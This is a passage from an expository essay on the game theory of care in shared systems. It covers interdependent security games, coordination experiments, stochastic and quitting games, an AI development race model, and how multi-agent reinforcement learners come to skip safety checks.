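If all ten agents are careless and a check costs 10, six of them have to change before the remaining four will follow voluntarily. If the agents are unequal, one may be enough. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives an example with three airlines, one of which is much more likely than the others to pass on a bomb. Screening costs each of the two safer airlines 85, but is worth only 71.25 to either of them when no other airline screens. Once the dangerous airline starts screening, the paper puts that value at 90, and both of the others follow.

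The change can also spread in stages. In a variant, one of the safer airlines has a screening cost of 95, so it won't screen when screening is worth only 90 to it. But the airline with a cost of 85 does begin to screen, and then the airline with a cost of 95 faces a risk only from its own bags. Screening is now worth 100 to it, so it begins to screen too.

Heal and Kunreuther use the term "critical coalition" for a group of agents whose switch to being careful would lead all the others to switch too. If each agent is equally likely to pass its failures to any of the others, the smallest critical coalition consists of the agents that do the most harm to the rest. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, add that this coalition is also the cheapest to change. For a shared database, this suggests starting with the agents that have permission to delete everything. How many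 of them must change depends on the cost of checking as well as on permissions, because agents for which checking is nearly worthwhile need little persuasion.

Tipping works only where universal care is an equilibrium. At a cost of 25 in the database example, nine careful agents could not induce the tenth to be careful, and each of the nine would want to skip its checks again. Finding the equilibria may also be hard when agents differ in whom they can harm. *Interdependent Defense Games* cites a proof that computing all the equilibria of a general interdependent security game is hard, although a fast method exists when each agent transfers the same risk to every other agent.

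### How costly a bad equilibrium can be

The usual measure of the damage is the price of anarchy, which *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) defines as total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by total cost in the best possible outcome. In the database example, the ratio is 8.9 when a check costs 10 and 3.6 when it costs 25. The ratio is larger for the cheaper check because skipping it wastes more.

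This ratio, the price of anarchy, can grow very fast with the number of agents. Universal carelessness is an equilibrium only if c is at least q(1 − q)^(n − 1)L. When c equals that threshold and q is 0.2, the ratio is 33 for ten agents and 343 for twenty. Adding agents makes an accident more likely when everyone is careless, but it also makes a check less valuable to each agent when the others are careless, so agents skip checks even when c is very small.

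Free-riding does much less damage in the example of companies that can leave the shared database. The equilibrium, in which seven companies leave, costs a total of 496, against 470 for the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is only 1.06. Published bounds also vary widely with the model:

- In networks where agents can protect themselves, buy insurance or do nothing, La (2015), in *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection*, studied how infections spread from one agent to its neighbours. La (2017), in *Effects of Degree Correlations in Interdependent Security*, reports that the price of anarchy in that model is at most a linear function of the average number of neighbours.
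- *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* has a far worse limit. This 2020 paper considers defenders who may misjudge probabilities and who divide a total security budget B between them. The ratio can come arbitrarily close to e^B, which is about 148 for a budget of 5.
- Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, study an attacker who observes the defences before choosing a target. When the targets are independent, defenders protect them too much, since each wants the attacker to go elsewhere. The price of anarchy rises in proportion to the number of defenders in the simpler models, but stays below a constant in the more general one.

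Lou and colleagues' result doesn't apply to carelessness, because an accident has no attacker to divert. But they also examined targets that can cause each other to fail. When the targets were strongly linked, dividing control among a moderate number of defenders led to substantial under-investment. Dividing it further could bring the outcome close to the best possible, so having more decision-makers doesn't always mean less care.

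All these ratios describe the worst equilibrium. When a check costs 10, the best equilibrium is fully efficient, so the actual damage depends on which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Which equilibrium people reach

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this with a weakest-link game. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Players earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest level in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Both outcomes are equilibria, as is any other level that everyone chooses. A player who chose 7 while another chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

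In groups of 14 to 16, nearly a third of players chose 7 in the first round, but someone always chose a much lower number. From the fourth round on, the lowest number was 1 in every group, and by the tenth round almost three quarters of players were choosing 1. When the experimenters made high numbers free, nearly everyone chose 7. Low choices returned when the experimenters restored the cost. Pairs did much better, and most of those who stayed together from round to round settled on 7.

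The payoffs help explain why group size mattered so much. Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to choose one of these too. Choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 if all the others choose 7, and 60 cents less otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all choose 7 is at least 50%. In a pair, this means the partner must be at least 50% likely to choose 7, but in a group of 16, each of the other 15 must be about 95% likely to do so, if they choose independently. A player in a large group can therefore be right to choose 1 even if they want the best outcome and believe that nearly everyone else does too.

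Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, argues that the players' uncertainty about one another drove the results, and that the standard theoretical criteria for choosing between equilibria don't explain them. Crawford instead treats the players as adapting from round to round. The experiment suggests we shouldn't assume that agents sharing a system will reach the good equilibrium just because it benefits everyone. However, the players' losses were certain once someone chose a low number, whereas a careless act in a shared system usually has no consequences.

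Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, tested how much that difference matters. They had 520 people, mostly undergraduates, play in pairs for ten rounds at a time before meeting a new partner. Each round, both players chose whether to pay 12 for protection. In the deterministic version, both lost 10 if one failed to pay and 16 if neither paid. In the random version, each failure to pay had a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of causing a loss to both players. The loss was 50, 25 or 19 respectively, so that expected losses stayed about the same.

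These random games are the one-round care model with two agents, repeated ten times. Protection cost 12 and reduced the player's own expected loss by at most 11.4, so a player who cared only about expected earnings in a single round would never pay. Both players would be better off if both paid.

| Version of the game | Share of choices in which players paid for protection |
|---|---|
| Certain losses | 57% |
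| Random losses, partner's choice shown | 31% |
| Random losses, partner's choice hidden | 35% |

People paid far more often than the one-round theory predicts, as expected when players have a fixed partner and can reward care and punish carelessness. In the deterministic version, experienced players stayed fairly careful until the eighth round, then cut back sharply in the last two, when little cooperation was left to protect.

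Players cooperated much less when losses were random, even though the average stakes had hardly changed. Kunreuther and colleagues found that players responded to luck as well as to their partners' choices. A player who had skipped protection while the partner paid for it was less likely to pay in the next round if no loss had occurred.

Players cooperated slightly less when they could see their partners' choices (31%) than when they could not (35%), though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had expected visibility to increase cooperation. Making carelessness visible may therefore do little on its own when most lapses are harmless. The experiment didn't test visibility combined with a penalty, which would give players a reason to act on what they saw.

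People also took less care when losses were rare and large than when they were frequent and small. Across both random versions, they paid for protection 26% of the time when a lapse had a 20% chance of causing a loss, 31% at 40% and 41% at 60%. The last increase may be partly because players had less to gain by skipping protection. If their partner paid, skipping it left them 2 better off on average at the two lower probabilities, but only 0.6 better off at 60%. Many lapses in real systems are far less likely than 20% to cause an accident, so players in those systems would have even fewer losses to learn from.

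## What changes when an accident alters the system's state

In the single-round game, each agent loses a fixed amount L in an accident. But much of the harm from losing a shared database comes later, while everyone waits for it to be restored. An agent's loss during that time depends on what a working database would have been worth to it, which depends on how careful the other agents will be in future.

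### The loss depends on future care

Let V_safe and V_unsafe be an agent's expected discounted payoffs from the safe and unsafe states onwards. An accident puts the system in the unsafe state at the next step, so it costs the agent

γ(V_safe − V_unsafe)

This replaces L, so the one-round care condition with k careless colleagues becomes

c ≤ q(1 − q)^k γ(V_safe − V_unsafe)

Suppose that an agent's net payoff is u per step in the safe state and nothing in the unsafe state. Accidents happen with probability p at each safe step, and the system recovers with probability ρ at each unsafe step. Subtracting the equation for one state's value from the other gives

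V_safe − V_unsafe = u / [1 − γ(1 − p − ρ)]

The difference shrinks as p rises, because an accident destroys less if another would soon have happened anyway. An agent that expects the others to be careless later therefore has less reason to be careful now.

### A two-state example

Ten agents share a database, and each lapse has a 20% chance of destroying it. Each agent earns 10 per step while the database works and nothing while it is down. A check costs 1 and is possible only in the safe state. Once down, the database has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, and γ is 0.9.

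If everyone is always careful, there are no accidents, and each agent earns 9 at every step:

V_safe = 9 + 0.9 V_safe, so V_safe = 90

V_unsafe = 0.9(0.1 V_safe + 0.9 V_unsafe), so V_unsafe ≈ 42.6

An agent then loses 0.9 × (90 − 42.6), or about 42.6, from an accident. Skipping one check saves the agent 1 but adds 0.2 × 42.6, or about 8.5, to its expected loss. In a discounted game, if no single departure from a strategy benefits an agent, no series of departures does either. Universal care is therefore a Markov perfect equilibrium.

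If everyone is always careless, the chance of an accident at each safe step is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Then V_safe is about 19.1 and V_unsafe about 9.1, and an agent loses about 9.1 from an accident. If one agent checks while the other nine don't, it lowers the chance of an accident by only 2.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.24. This is less than the 1 it gives up to check, so universal carelessness is also a Markov perfect equilibrium.

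The value of a check depends on what the others do both now and later:

| | Everyone careful from the next step on | Everyone careless from the next step on |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine are careful now | 8.53 | 1.81 |
| The other nine are careless now | 1.14 | 0.24 |

Since the check costs 1, an agent would skip it only in the bottom-right case, where the others are careless both now and later. If all ten agents believed that everyone would be careful from the next step on, each would check now, even if it expected the other nine to skip. Universal carelessness is an equilibrium here because the agents expect it to continue. It would not be an equilibrium in a one-round game with a fixed loss of 42.6.

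With a different cost c, universal care gives each agent V_safe = 10(10 − c), and an accident costs about 47% of that. Checking is then in each agent's interest if

c ≤ 0.2 × 4.74 × (10 − c)

which holds up to a cost of about 4.87. With a fixed loss of 42.6, the limit would have been 8.5. Here it is lower because expensive checks make the safe state less valuable, and so give agents less reason to protect it.

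Universal care is still better for the group than universal carelessness until the cost of care reaches about 8.1. Between 4.87 and 8.1, agents whose strategies depend only on the current state will all be careless, although they would all prefer universal care. Universal carelessness is an equilibrium at any cost above 0.24, so between 0.24 and 4.87 the outcome depends on what the agents expect of each other.

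In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026), Vahmian and Paarporn find a similar trap in a model of over-use. Several decision-makers, such as neighbouring governments, each choose how heavily their population draws on one resource. The model has infinitely many equilibria in which the resource collapses. In each, no decision-maker gains by holding back, because the others take enough to destroy the resource anyway.

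### Patience, recovery and end dates

When each check costs 1, universal care is an equilibrium if the discount factor γ is at least 0.37. Less patient agents give too little weight to the future outage to sustain it.

Faster recovery makes each accident less harmful, which weakens the incentive to prevent one. If the database always recovered after a single unsafe step, universal care would be an equilibrium only for checks costing up to 1.53, compared with 4.87 under slow recovery. When a check costs 2, ten careful agents each have a V_safe of 80 with slow recovery. With fast recovery, care is no longer an equilibrium, and V_safe falls to about 55. Better backups can therefore leave everyone worse off if the agents respond by dropping their checks. When a check costs 1, care remains an equilibrium with fast recovery, and an accident does less harm.

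A known end date can also undermine care. Suppose the companies will retire the database after a fixed number of steps. On the last step, an accident can't reduce later payoffs, so nobody checks. One step earlier, an accident would lose an agent 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a check is worth at most 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. If checks cost 1, the agents can be careful until the last step. If checks cost 2, everyone is careless on the second-last step too, and on every step before it, because a check is never worth more than about 1.81 when everyone will be careless afterwards. With no end date, the agents could sustain care at more than twice that cost.

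### What memory adds

Unlike Markov strategies, strategies with memory can punish a lapse that did no damage.

If every agent can read a log of all the checks, they could agree to be careful until someone skips a check, and then to be careless forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The threat is credible because universal carelessness is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by checking when the others don't.

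When a check costs 6, memoryless agents would all be careless. With the log, an agent keeps checking because this gives it an expected total payoff of 40. If it skipped a check, it would earn 10 now and expect about 15.4 from the careless future that follows, for a total of about 25.4.

If agents see only accidents, they cannot respond to a lapse that did no harm. They could agree to become careless forever after the first accident. An agent that skips a check then saves 6 but has a 20% chance of losing about 27.8 in future payoff. The expected loss is about 5.6, less than the 6 it saves, so the agreement does not keep agents careful.

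The gap widens when lapses are less dangerous. This table gives the highest cost at which universal care is an equilibrium, with the other numbers unchanged.

| What agents respond to | A lapse causes an accident 20% of the time | A lapse causes an accident 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current state | 4.87 | 0.45 |
| Past accidents | 5.85 | 0.56 |
| Past lapses | 7.46 | 2.84 |

Permanent carelessness is the worst punishment the others can impose on an agent in this game, so no other threat would raise these limits. The group does better with universal care than with universal carelessness up to a cost of 8.1 in the 20% case and 3.1 in the 1% case. A readable log therefore makes care possible over most of that range. Reacting only to accidents adds little, especially when lapses rarely cause harm.

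Accident-based punishment is even harder in real systems. If a disk failure can also bring the database down, the agents will eventually carry out the threat even though nobody has lapsed. They could forgive each accident after a while, but that would weaken the deterrent. The agents also can't tell from an accident who caused it, and the only punishment in this game falls on all ten of them. Punishing only the careless agent would do less harm, but that requires evidence of who skipped the check.

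### Games that get worse after a defection

The agents discussed so far work out their best replies. Evolutionary game theory instead studies which behaviour spreads when successful players reproduce or are imitated. Christian Hilbe and three co-authors applied this approach to stochastic games in 2018. The group's follow-up, *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, describes the earlier work as suggesting that feedback between behaviour and the environment can reinforce cooperation.

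Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) explain and use the 2018 framework in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*. Two players repeatedly play a donation game, in which a cooperator takes a loss to give the other player a larger benefit and a defector does nothing. The benefit is larger in a rich state than in a poor one. If either player defects in the rich state, the next round takes place in the poor state.

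Patra and colleagues compare three rules for returning to the rich state. The strictest requires both players to cooperate in the poor state, and a milder rule requires at least one to cooperate. Under the mildest, the rich state returns after one round whatever the players do, so the poor state works as a "time-out". This corresponds to a database that always recovers in one step. Under the strictest rule, recovery depends on cooperation. The two-state care example leaves this out because its agents have nothing to do while the database is down.

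They also test a memory-based strategy, in which a player estimates from past rounds how likely the opponent is to cooperate in each situation and then cooperates at those rates. Many simpler strategies cannot displace it, and it increases both cooperation and the time spent in the rich state. How well it does depends on the recovery rule and on which other strategies are present.

Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Game Transitions*, put such games on a network in which each player has k neighbours. At each step a random player dies, and the neighbours compete to fill the place, with higher earners more likely to succeed. When the game never changes and payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, evolution favours cooperation if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds k. Su and colleagues found that changing games lower this threshold. If mutual cooperation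 leads to the richer game and anything else leads to the poorer one, the condition becomes

b₁/c > k − [(k − 1)/2] × (b₁ − b₂)/c

where b₁ and b₂ are the benefits in the richer and poorer games. With 100 neighbours, a cost of 1 and a difference in benefits of only 1, the required ratio falls from 100 to 50.5.

Of the eight deterministic rules that Su and colleagues examined, only those that moved players to the richer game after mutual cooperation and to the poorer one after one-sided defection made cooperation easier. Reversing both responses raised the threshold for cooperation to 150.5. What happened after mutual defection hardly mattered, since two defectors earn nothing in either game.

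In these examples, a one-sided defection always degrades the game, but a careless action usually does no damage. Su and colleagues also give a formula for random changes, in which the benefit to cooperation is proportional to the chance that a one-sided defection leads to the poorer game. If that chance were 20%, the threshold in their example would be 90.1. At 1% it would be 99.5, which is almost no improvement. Rare accidents therefore support cooperation much less than certain degradation does.

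The result also depends on the kind of dilemma. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to networks of any shape and to other games. Changes in the game favoured cooperation in donation games, but not in public goods games, where the players share the benefit of each contribution equally, or in snowdrift games, where two cooperators split the cost. A database check also protects the agent that makes it, so the care game resembles a public goods game more than a donation game, and the favourable results for donation games may not carry over to it.

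### Accidents that cannot be undone

If nobody can ever restore the database, ρ is zero. When a check costs 1, an agent in a careful group then loses 81 from an accident instead of 42.6. Universal care is sustainable at check costs up to 6.43 instead of 4.87. In a careless group, the loss from an accident rises only from 9.1 to 10, because the database would soon have been lost anyway. Universal carelessness therefore remains an equilibrium even when the damage is permanent.

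Solan and Vieille studied the extreme case, in which one action ends play for certain, in *Quitting Games* (2001). At each stage, every player either continues or quits. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoffs depend on who quit. If nobody ever quits, everyone gets 0. If every lapse caused a permanent accident, a careless action would correspond to quitting.

When any player who quit alone would get a payoff below 0, the simple solution is that nobody ever quits, because no player would gain by being the only one to do so. This covers shared systems whose loss hurts the agent that caused it more than any saving could offset. The problem is harder when ending the game would benefit some players, as when a company gains customers from an outage that also affects its rivals.

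Equilibria in such games can require players to take turns. Suppose three players sit in a circle. A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player gets 3 and the remaining player gets 0. A player who quits at the same time as someone else gets at most 1. In one equilibrium, the players take turns, and whoever's turn it is quits with probability one half while the others continue. The player whose turn it is gets 1 by quitting and expects 1 from continuing, so it is willing to do either. The next player expects 2 by waiting, more than it would get by quitting. The third expects 1 by waiting and can't get more by quitting. The simplest equilibrium of a four-player example in *Quitting Games* is also a cycle.

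Mathematicians don't know whether every quitting game has an approximate equilibrium, meaning one in which no player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. Fink's existence proof for discounted games doesn't apply, because quitting games have no discounting. They also have no final stage from which to work backwards.

Every quitting game with two or three players has an approximate equilibrium. Solan proved the three-player case in 1999, showing that there is always an approximate equilibrium in which either the players use the same probabilities at every stage or at most one player at a time has any chance of quitting. Solan and Vieille later found a four-player game that has an approximate equilibrium, but not one of either kind. The general four-player case was still open in 2017, according to Solan and Solan's *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems*.

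Shared signals make the problem easier. *Correlated Equilibrium in Quitting Games* proves that an approximate equilibrium always exists if a device sends each player one signal before play begins. Solan and Solan proved the same when players see a public random signal at every stage. The players use the signals to determine whose turn it is to quit with a small probability.

*Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, 2026) shows that players in some stopping games don't need a separate signal. Stopping games are like quitting games, except that the payoffs can change over time and players can receive new information. If the information still to come always contains enough randomness, as an endless series of public coin tosses would, players can use it as their signal, and an approximate equilibrium exists for any number of players. With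 three players, an approximate equilibrium exists even without this randomness.

Their theorem for larger groups doesn't cover ordinary quitting games, in which players receive no random information from outside. Nobody has yet shown whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff, which is one that approximate equilibria can support for all sufficiently patient players. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) calls this broader problem open and challenging. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) proves that undiscounted equilibrium payoffs exist in one more class of games, but leaves the general case open.

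Even if we knew that an equilibrium exists, we would still have to find it. *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues, 2026) adapts a recursive method to characterise some of the payoffs that approximate equilibria can produce. The gap in the theory matters little for the database example, where agents discount the future and an accident hurts them all.

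### A race in which the leader sets the risk

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study an irreversible accident that becomes more likely as technology gets further ahead of safety. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down in this way without government intervention.

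Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The danger depends on D, the distance between the more capable firm and this threshold. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time, is

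λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

The term λ₀ allows the hazard to jump as soon as the leading firm passes the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows, but each further unit of distance adds no more hazard than the one before. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

This is a weakest-link system, because the more reckless firm alone determines the risk. If the follower slows down, the danger stays the same. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a leader above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

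Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate e^(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Because α > β > 0, each firm gains from its own progress, loses from its rival's, and gains if both advance equally. Development itself costs nothing, so a firm that takes more care gives up only growth.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, with pacing, in which firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. They summarise the danger as an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard. The equilibria then depend on two cutoffs. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

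| Effective hazard | Markov perfect equilibria | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but no permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing | Above 1 |

At the lower cutoff, the extra growth from racing together exactly offsets the danger. Below it, either firm would abandon a pacing agreement, because racing gives it a higher payoff whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff is above the lower one because a firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its rival keeps growing, so the firm loses growth at the rate (1 − g)α, and the safety it gains lasts only until the rival overtakes it.

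Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. For two firms level at the threshold, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit, and permanent racing about 0.345. But if the rival will race regardless, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing immediately and only 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing. Like the database agents, both firms would prefer the careful equilibrium, but neither can bring it about alone.

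Whether firms end up safe also depends on where they start, even when they follow the same equilibrium strategies. In the pacing equilibrium, tied firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race forever, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed to danger for too long. An agreement to slow down may therefore have to come before the leader gets too far ahead of safety.

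Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh show that, under their assumptions about the hazard, the drop in the extra growth a firm gains by racing instead of pacing outweighs this effect. However, when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, the racing equilibrium remains even if safety progress is close to the maximum development speed.

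Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that depend on the whole history. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The same condition applies to Markov strategies, so memory doesn't make permanent pacing possible at any lower level of danger. Memory helped a great deal in the database game because a harmless lapse left the state unchanged. Here, a firm that breaks the agreement becomes visibly more capable than its rival, so the current state already reveals the breach.

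This changes when firms can hide their progress. In an extension of the model, a firm deploys its capabilities a fixed time L after developing them. Until then they stay secret and bring neither profit nor danger. A firm can therefore race unnoticed for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. Pacing fails whatever the delay if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard also stays below the upper cutoff at every distance, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough.

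With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same numbers as before, the longest delay that still permits pacing is about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a cheating firm can gain a lead of about 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work inside the company.

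The model leaves out harm to anyone but the two firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that considered this harm would find pacing easier to sustain. Firms that consider only their own profits may race when the public would want them to slow down, even if each can see exactly what the other is doing.

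## How reinforcement learners come to be careful or careless

The firms and agents in the last two sections know what care costs and how dangerous a lapse is. A reinforcement learner has to infer both from its rewards, so it can end up careless even when care would serve its own interests.

Suppose ten independent learners share the two-state database, and nobody adjusts their rewards. Earnings (10 per working step), the recovery rate and γ (0.9) are the same as before, but a check now reduces an agent's reward by 0.3 and a lapse causes an accident 1% of the time. If the other nine are careful, a check spares an agent an expected loss of 0.46, so universal care is an equilibrium, but the learners still have to find it.

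### How one accident changes the estimates

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step the learner corrects the estimate for the action it just took. Geng, Barfuss and Chen (2026), in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, use this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

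Here r is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose α is 0.1 and a learner estimates the value of both checking and lapsing at 97 when the database works, and the value of a failed database at 45.95. When everyone is careful, these are the true values of checking and of a failed database. The learner's next step then has four possible outcomes.

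| What happens | New evidence | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| It checks, no accident | 9.7 + 0.9 × 97 = 97 | Checking stays at 97 |
| It lapses, no accident | 10 + 0.9 × 97 = 97.3 | Lapsing rises to 97.03 |
| It lapses, accident | 10 + 0.9 × 45.95 = 51.4 | Lapsing falls to 92.4 |
| It checks, another agent causes an accident | 9.7 + 0.9 × 45.95 = 51.1 | Checking falls to 92.4 |

The true value of a lapse is about 96.8, slightly less than the value of a check. The learner never sees this average in a single lapse, because each one returns 97.3 nearly every time and 51.4 once in a hundred.

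After an accident of its own, the learner's estimate for lapsing falls below its estimate for checking. Each harmless lapse then raises the estimate for lapsing, and 27 in a row bring it back above 97. The learner has a 76% chance of getting through 27 lapses without another accident.

### Rare accidents

If each lapse has a 1% chance of causing an accident, 37% of learners see no accident in their first 100 lapses, and 5% see none in 300. In these learners' experience, lapsing has always earned 0.3 more reward than checking. Barfuss's textbook *Complex Systems Modeling of Human Environment Interactions* (2025) lists rare events among the main difficulties of learning from experience alone.

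Longer experience doesn't solve the problem if the learning rate, α, stays high. With α at 0.1, an accident loses half its weight in the learner's estimate after about seven more lapses. A learner that lapsed forever and kept valuing a working database at 97 would rank lapsing above checking about three-quarters of the time, even though checking is actually better.

A lower learning rate helps because the estimate then averages over more lapses. With α at 0.001, an accident takes about 700 lapses to lose half its weight, long enough for several more accidents to occur, and the learner ranks the two actions correctly most of the time. Geng and colleagues show that when learning rates are low, the states of the environment settle quickly into a stable pattern while the Q-values change slowly. Such a learner responds much more to how often accidents happen in the long run than to whether one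 has just happened. However, it needs many more lapses to learn, and some of them destroy the database.

Overestimates of the risk also tend to last longer than underestimates. A lucky learner goes on lapsing until it has an accident, which takes 100 lapses on average. A learner that has just had an accident stops lapsing, so it gathers little evidence to change its estimate. If it lapses only in the 5% of steps when it happens to try something different, the 27 harmless lapses take about 540 steps. A lone learner would therefore tend to have long careful spells, each following an accident, and shorter careless ones.

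### Exploration as carelessness

A learner can discover the consequences of lapsing only by lapsing. Under the usual rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the two actions are checking and lapsing and ε is 10%, half of the random choices are lapses on average, so the learner will lapse in about 5% of steps even when its estimates favor checking.

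*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) gives the probability that at least one of n agents is exploring as 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is 65% for the ten agents here. Some exploratory actions are checks, so each agent lapses in only 5% of steps, and the probability of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Ten agents that have all learned to be careful therefore still expose the database in 40% of its working steps. It would fail in all of those steps if every lapse caused an accident. With a 1% chance of an accident per lapse, it fails in about five of every 1,000 working steps.

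Some learners explore less when they see a larger difference between actions. They choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and β, the choice intensity, sets how strongly they favour the higher estimate. This can produce even more lapses when the stakes in a single choice are small. In the database example, the true values of checking and skipping differ by only 0.16, so with β at 1, a learner with exactly correct estimates would skip 46% of its checks.

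Barfuss's textbook shows the trade-off with a single learner. In a prosperous state, a cautious action always gives a reward of 0.8, while a risky one gives 1 but has a 20% chance of causing a collapse into a degraded state. The degraded state gives no reward, and only the cautious action can lead out of it, with a 10% chance at each step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the learner does best by always being cautious.

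- With β at 1, the learner valued the actions in roughly the right order, but its choices were still close to random after 10,000 steps.
- With β at 100, it explored too little, and what it learned depended on luck.
- When β rose gradually from 1 towards 50 and the learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the learner consistently found the cautious policy, in fewer than about 4,000 steps.

That success depended on collapses being fairly likely. Each risky action had a 20% chance of causing one, so the learner experienced many while it was still exploring. An exploration schedule that suits a 20% risk could end long before a learner can accurately estimate a 1% risk.

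Exploration can also affect what a group learns. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of deep Q-learners, which estimate Q-values with a neural network, in a social dilemma. Averaged over 30 runs, cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased and as the payoffs became harsher. With little exploration, cooperation stayed high even when the payoffs favoured defection. But all the agents shared one policy, so independent learners might respond differently.

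### Blame for other agents' lapses

All ten learners experience an accident as the same outage, and each lowers its estimate for the action it has just taken. If one agent lapsed and nine checked, the one that lapsed lowers its estimate for lapsing, while the other nine lower their estimates for checking from 97 to 92.4. Any of those nine that still values lapsing above 92.4 will probably skip its next check, so one exploratory lapse can make several careful agents careless.

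Over a long period these mistakes should cancel out. When lapses are independent, other agents' accidents are as likely to follow a learner's checks as its lapses, so they lower its estimates for both actions. The difference between the two estimates still reflects the learner's own effect on the risk, but it is much harder to detect. If the other nine agents are always careful, accidents never follow a check, so a single accident is enough to show that lapses are dangerous. If they are always careless, an accident follows 8.6% of checks and 9.6% of lapses. A learner would then need about 15,500 trials of each action to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

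The other agents are unlikely to stay the same for that long. Palmer and colleagues point out that many learning methods are proven to reach a solution, but the proofs assume that the environment's rules don't change. When several independent learners update at once, each one changes the environment for the others.

Blame does become biased when agents lapse together. If all ten agents always lapsed in the same steps, accidents would never follow a check but would follow 9.6% of lapses. Each learner would then overestimate the effect of its own check nearly tenfold, an error that in this case would favour care.

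### Early carelessness by others

Learners can also settle on poor behaviour when there is no luck in the rewards. The standard illustration is the climb game, in which two players choose among three actions and both receive the reward shown. Palmer and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B | Second player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First player: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
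| First player: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both players to choose A. But untrained learners choose at random, and against a random partner the first player averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C. The second player's averages also favour C, so both learn to play it. The first player then finds that, against C, B earns 6 and C earns 5, and switches to B. The second player does better by switching too, and each earns 7. Neither will now try A for long, because a player who moves to A alone gets −30.

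In relative overgeneralisation, each learner judges an action by its average result across whatever its partner happens to be doing, so it rejects an action that works only when the partner takes the same action.

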